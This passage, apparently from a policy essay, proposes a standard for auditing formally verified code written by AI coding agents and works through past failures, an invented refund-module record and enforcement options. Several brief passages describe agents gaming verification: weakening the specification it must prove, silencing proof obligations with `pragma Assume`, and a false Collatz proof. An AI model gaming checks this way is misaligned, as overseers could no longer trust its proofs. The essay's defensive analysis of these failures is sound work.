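The standard would have to require a new check after any change to the code, the specification, a library, the compiler or the settings. The evidence is a log with a result for every deployed version. Any change to the specification must go back to the approver, because otherwise an agent could pass every check by weakening the theorem it has to prove.

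Frequent checks are hard to arrange because a full run on Philipp's collection takes hours, while the company that He and colleagues followed averaged over 230 pull requests a day. A realistic rule would require checking the affected modules after each change and doing a full run before each deployment.

The last requirement is a package containing the source, specification, proofs, tools and commands an auditor needs to reproduce the results. This is feasible even when no person has read the code. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), Claude models wrote all the code and proofs, people reviewed only the specifications, and anyone can recheck the results on a laptop. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) includes a scale for scientific code whose highest level also requires outsiders to state publicly that they have reproduced the results. The paper warns that these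 outsiders may all repeat the same misunderstanding.

An auditor learns little from rerunning the developer's script if it reports success on every input. The package therefore needs controls, meaning a faulty program that the check must reject and a correct one that it must accept. Someone must also investigate when a control gives the wrong result, as Sion and April's experiment shows. Their test software ran some tests incorrectly, so those tests failed on every program, including one known to be correct. Of the 323 tests the researchers at first counted as invalid, 282 had failed for this reason. The fault was discovered because the building agent rejected the complaints about its code.

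Companies that want to keep their code secret could commit to their evidence in advance, in a form that hides the contents, and reveal the proof only in an audit, as Avni and colleagues propose. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes certificates that a verifier can check without repeating the whole computation or seeing all the private data.

### Five known failures

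The table applies the requirements to five failures from the sections on specifications and on false proofs.

| Failure | Most relevant requirement | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Transposed SSH key | Risk tier and approval | Caught, at the latest by the high tier's test against an independent program |
| Unverified archive parser | Coverage list and risk tier | Caught by fuzzing |
| Runtime overflow | Trust list | Passes, unless fuzzing happens to reach it |
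| Silenced obligations | Trust list | Caught |
| False Collatz proof | Second check | Caught by an up-to-date nanoda, missed by a week-old one |

An SSH program belongs in the high tier, so someone would have had to specify the order of the four fields. The agent might have specified the wrong order, and the approver would then have had to notice the difference from the SSH standard. If the approver missed it, the required test against an independent program would have exposed the error, as OpenSSH did in practice.

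The coverage list would have shown that the archive parser had no theorems. Proving a theorem about it might not have helped, because ordinary Lean theorems don't account for memory limits, and the parser crashed when it tried to allocate too much memory. But lean-zip reads files from untrusted sources, so it belongs in at least the middle tier, which requires the kind of fuzzing that exposed the crash described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

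The overflow in Lean's runtime would have passed this standard. The trust list would have included the runtime, but none of the eight requirements calls for inspecting a trusted component. Fuzzing the archive parser could have exposed the overflow, since a false file size can trigger both the overflow and the parser's own fault. In a program whose parser checked file sizes, the overflow could have stayed hidden. The list would still help once the overflow was found, because everyone whose record named an affected version would know to update.

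The silenced obligations are the easiest case because a search for `pragma Assume` takes seconds and Philipp's agent had no good reason for those entries. The Collatz "disproof" used no suspicious axioms and could get past Lean's recommended tool, so only the second check could have stopped it.

Requirements written after reading about five failures will catch most of those failures, so this is a weak test. The shop's rules did not specify where the refund should go. If the approver had also forgotten to specify this, the refund to a stranger's card would have met all eight requirements.

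### A record for a small module

Suppose the shop has an agent write `refund_gate`, which every refund must pass through. Everything in this record is invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Module | `refund_gate` 1.3, 420 lines of Rust |
| Risk tier | Middle, because a fault could lose money |
| Specification | Three rules in plain language, approved by the head of customer service; 31 lines of Lean, approved by an outside engineer; both older than the code |
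| Proved (290 lines) | No run-time errors; every refund is above zero and at most the price paid; no order gets two refunds; money goes only to the card used for the purchase |
| Tested (95 lines) | Code that reads requests: 40 million fuzzing inputs, no crash |
| Neither (35 lines) | Code that writes the activity log |
| Tests of the whole module | All 24 sample refunds that should succeed do |
| Axioms | Lean's three standard ones, and one stating that the database checks for an earlier refund and records the new one in a single step |
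| Exclusions | The 130 lines outside the proofs |
| Trusted components | Aeneas, the Rust compiler, Linux, the database, the payment company's service |
| Second check | Lean's kernel and nanoda, both the newest releases that day, accepted all 61 theorems |
| Binary | Two machines built identical files; the file on the server has the same digest |
| Last change | 18 lines of code; 9 theorems needed new proofs; specification unchanged |
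| Rerun | One command, 11 minutes on a laptop; the check rejected 22 of 25 altered versions, and the other 3 changes were harmless |
| Open question | Whether the 30-day refund period starts with the order or the delivery |

At $3 a line, the proofs would cost about $870. A reviewer who covers 100 lines an hour needs about 20 minutes for the specification, compared with more than four hours for the code.

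An auditor would probably start with the extra axiom, since the proof that no order gets two refunds depends on it. The auditor would next examine the 24 sample refunds, which are the only evidence that the gate ever pays anyone. The record also has no entry for a payment that gets lost after the database has recorded it, which would leave the customer with no refund and no way to ask again. The shop's managers can at least see from the open question, an idea borrowed from Sion and April's contract, that they still have a decision to make.

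### Who could set and enforce the standard

The AI laboratories could act soonest, because they control the coding agents and could have them produce most of such a record automatically. But they would be judging their own products. Sion and April adapt three kinds of independence from an older standard for checking software: the verifier should not share the builder's context, be under the builder's control, or gain from the builder's success. A laboratory that checks its own agent's code can meet the first condition by using a fresh copy of the model, but will find the third hard to meet.

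NIST is better placed to write the text. Under its agent initiative, NIST analyses gaps in existing standards and supports industry groups that fill them. One such gap is that no standard covers proofs by agents. When the initiative began, ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reported that NIST would announce guidelines and other results in the coming months, but the guidelines will be voluntary.

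ISO and IEC could make the standard international, as happened with the Common Criteria. Companies that sell in many countries would prefer a single standard to a different one in each country, but international committees usually take years to agree.

Sector regulators have the strongest powers, since an aviation authority can ground an aircraft. They already grade software by risk and ask for independent checks, so they would mainly need to add the trust list and the second check. However, their rules would not cover the online shop.

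Government buyers can make a voluntary standard a condition of sale, much as federal agencies require FIPS 140 for cryptography. The most promising route seems to be a NIST guideline that federal buyers write into their contracts. This needs no new regulator and could start with high-tier code, where proofs are already affordable.

Insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that keep such records, and could adjust their terms every year. To set the discount, they would need to know how much less often proved software causes losses, but there is probably too little proved software in use to tell.

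Auditors also have to rerun the records, and California has taken a step toward creating them. According to the California State Senate, the new law SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" from 1 January. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An earlier version of SB 813, described by the California State Assembly, would have required a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards. These measures cover AI systems and models, not the programs they write, but an organisation qualified to assess a model could probably learn to rerun a proof.

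### Objections

*Cost to small developers.* The refund gate's proofs would cost less than many companies spend on a day of consulting, and the low tier requires no proofs at all. An independent verifier of the kind Sion and April tested used at most about 126,000 tokens per service, probably no more than a few dollars' worth. A bigger problem is that a developer who works alone has nobody to approve the specification and may not be able to read Lean. Volunteers who give their code away shouldn't have to pay for any of this, so the duty should fall on the company that sells or deploys the software. Even so, a standard would probably push small sellers toward ready-made verified components.

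*False assurance.* A certificate may lead people to trust more than the proof covers. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026) describes the company's publication of five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries, and quotes the libraries' developers as replying that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Both statements could be true, and a customer who has only heard that a library is "verified" cannot tell which parts that includes. A public coverage list would show which parts, but customers like simple labels, and many would look only for the word "conforms". Sion and April refuse to combine their evidence into a single score, and a standard should likewise forbid any badge that appears without the coverage list, though this would only reduce the problem.

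*Lock-in to a few tools.* A checker applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it, so dependence on one AI company is not much of a risk. Philipp noticed no change in quality when he switched models partway through. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system for agents' commitments that accepts proofs from any model.

Dependence on one proof language is more serious. Lean has several independent kernels, while GNATprove normally accepts an obligation once one of its solvers has proved it. Under a strict reading, the requirement for a second check would disqualify Philipp's entire collection and in effect require everybody to use Lean. The standard could instead accept agreement between two unrelated solvers, although the part of GNATprove that generates the obligations would still have no second check. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* offers another option, in which agents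 build verified checkers for the solvers' answers so that nobody has to trust the solvers.

Standards change more slowly than models. The aviation standard dates from 2011, while Lean's kernel needed repairs several times in one summer. A standard that named approved versions would be out of date before it was published, so the eight requirements name no model or version. A separate public list of accepted checkers could be updated weekly. The tiers would need revision as proofs become easier to produce, but an outdated standard would usually be too lax rather than too strict, because its requirements would have become easier to meet.

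Most of the eight requirements are process rules, which partly meets the objection that process rules or liability would do more good than proofs. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) supports the objection by citing a finding that the maintainability of AI-assisted code depends on the process around it, not on the model. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* also lists things certification needs besides proofs, including process evidence, validated requirements, independence and version control. A company could apply the approval, the coverage list, the link to the binary and the record to code that it had only tested. For low-tier code, and probably for much of the middle tier, these would do more good than the proofs.

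Liability lets a company that must pay for its faults choose the cheapest way to prevent them. It works badly when the harm is spread over millions of users or when nobody can trace it to a fault, and both are common with weak cryptography. It also comes too late for people whose messages an attacker has already read. If a case does reach court, the judge still has to decide whether the company took reasonable care. A record that an expert witness can rerun would be much better evidence of that than a statement that engineers had reviewed the code.
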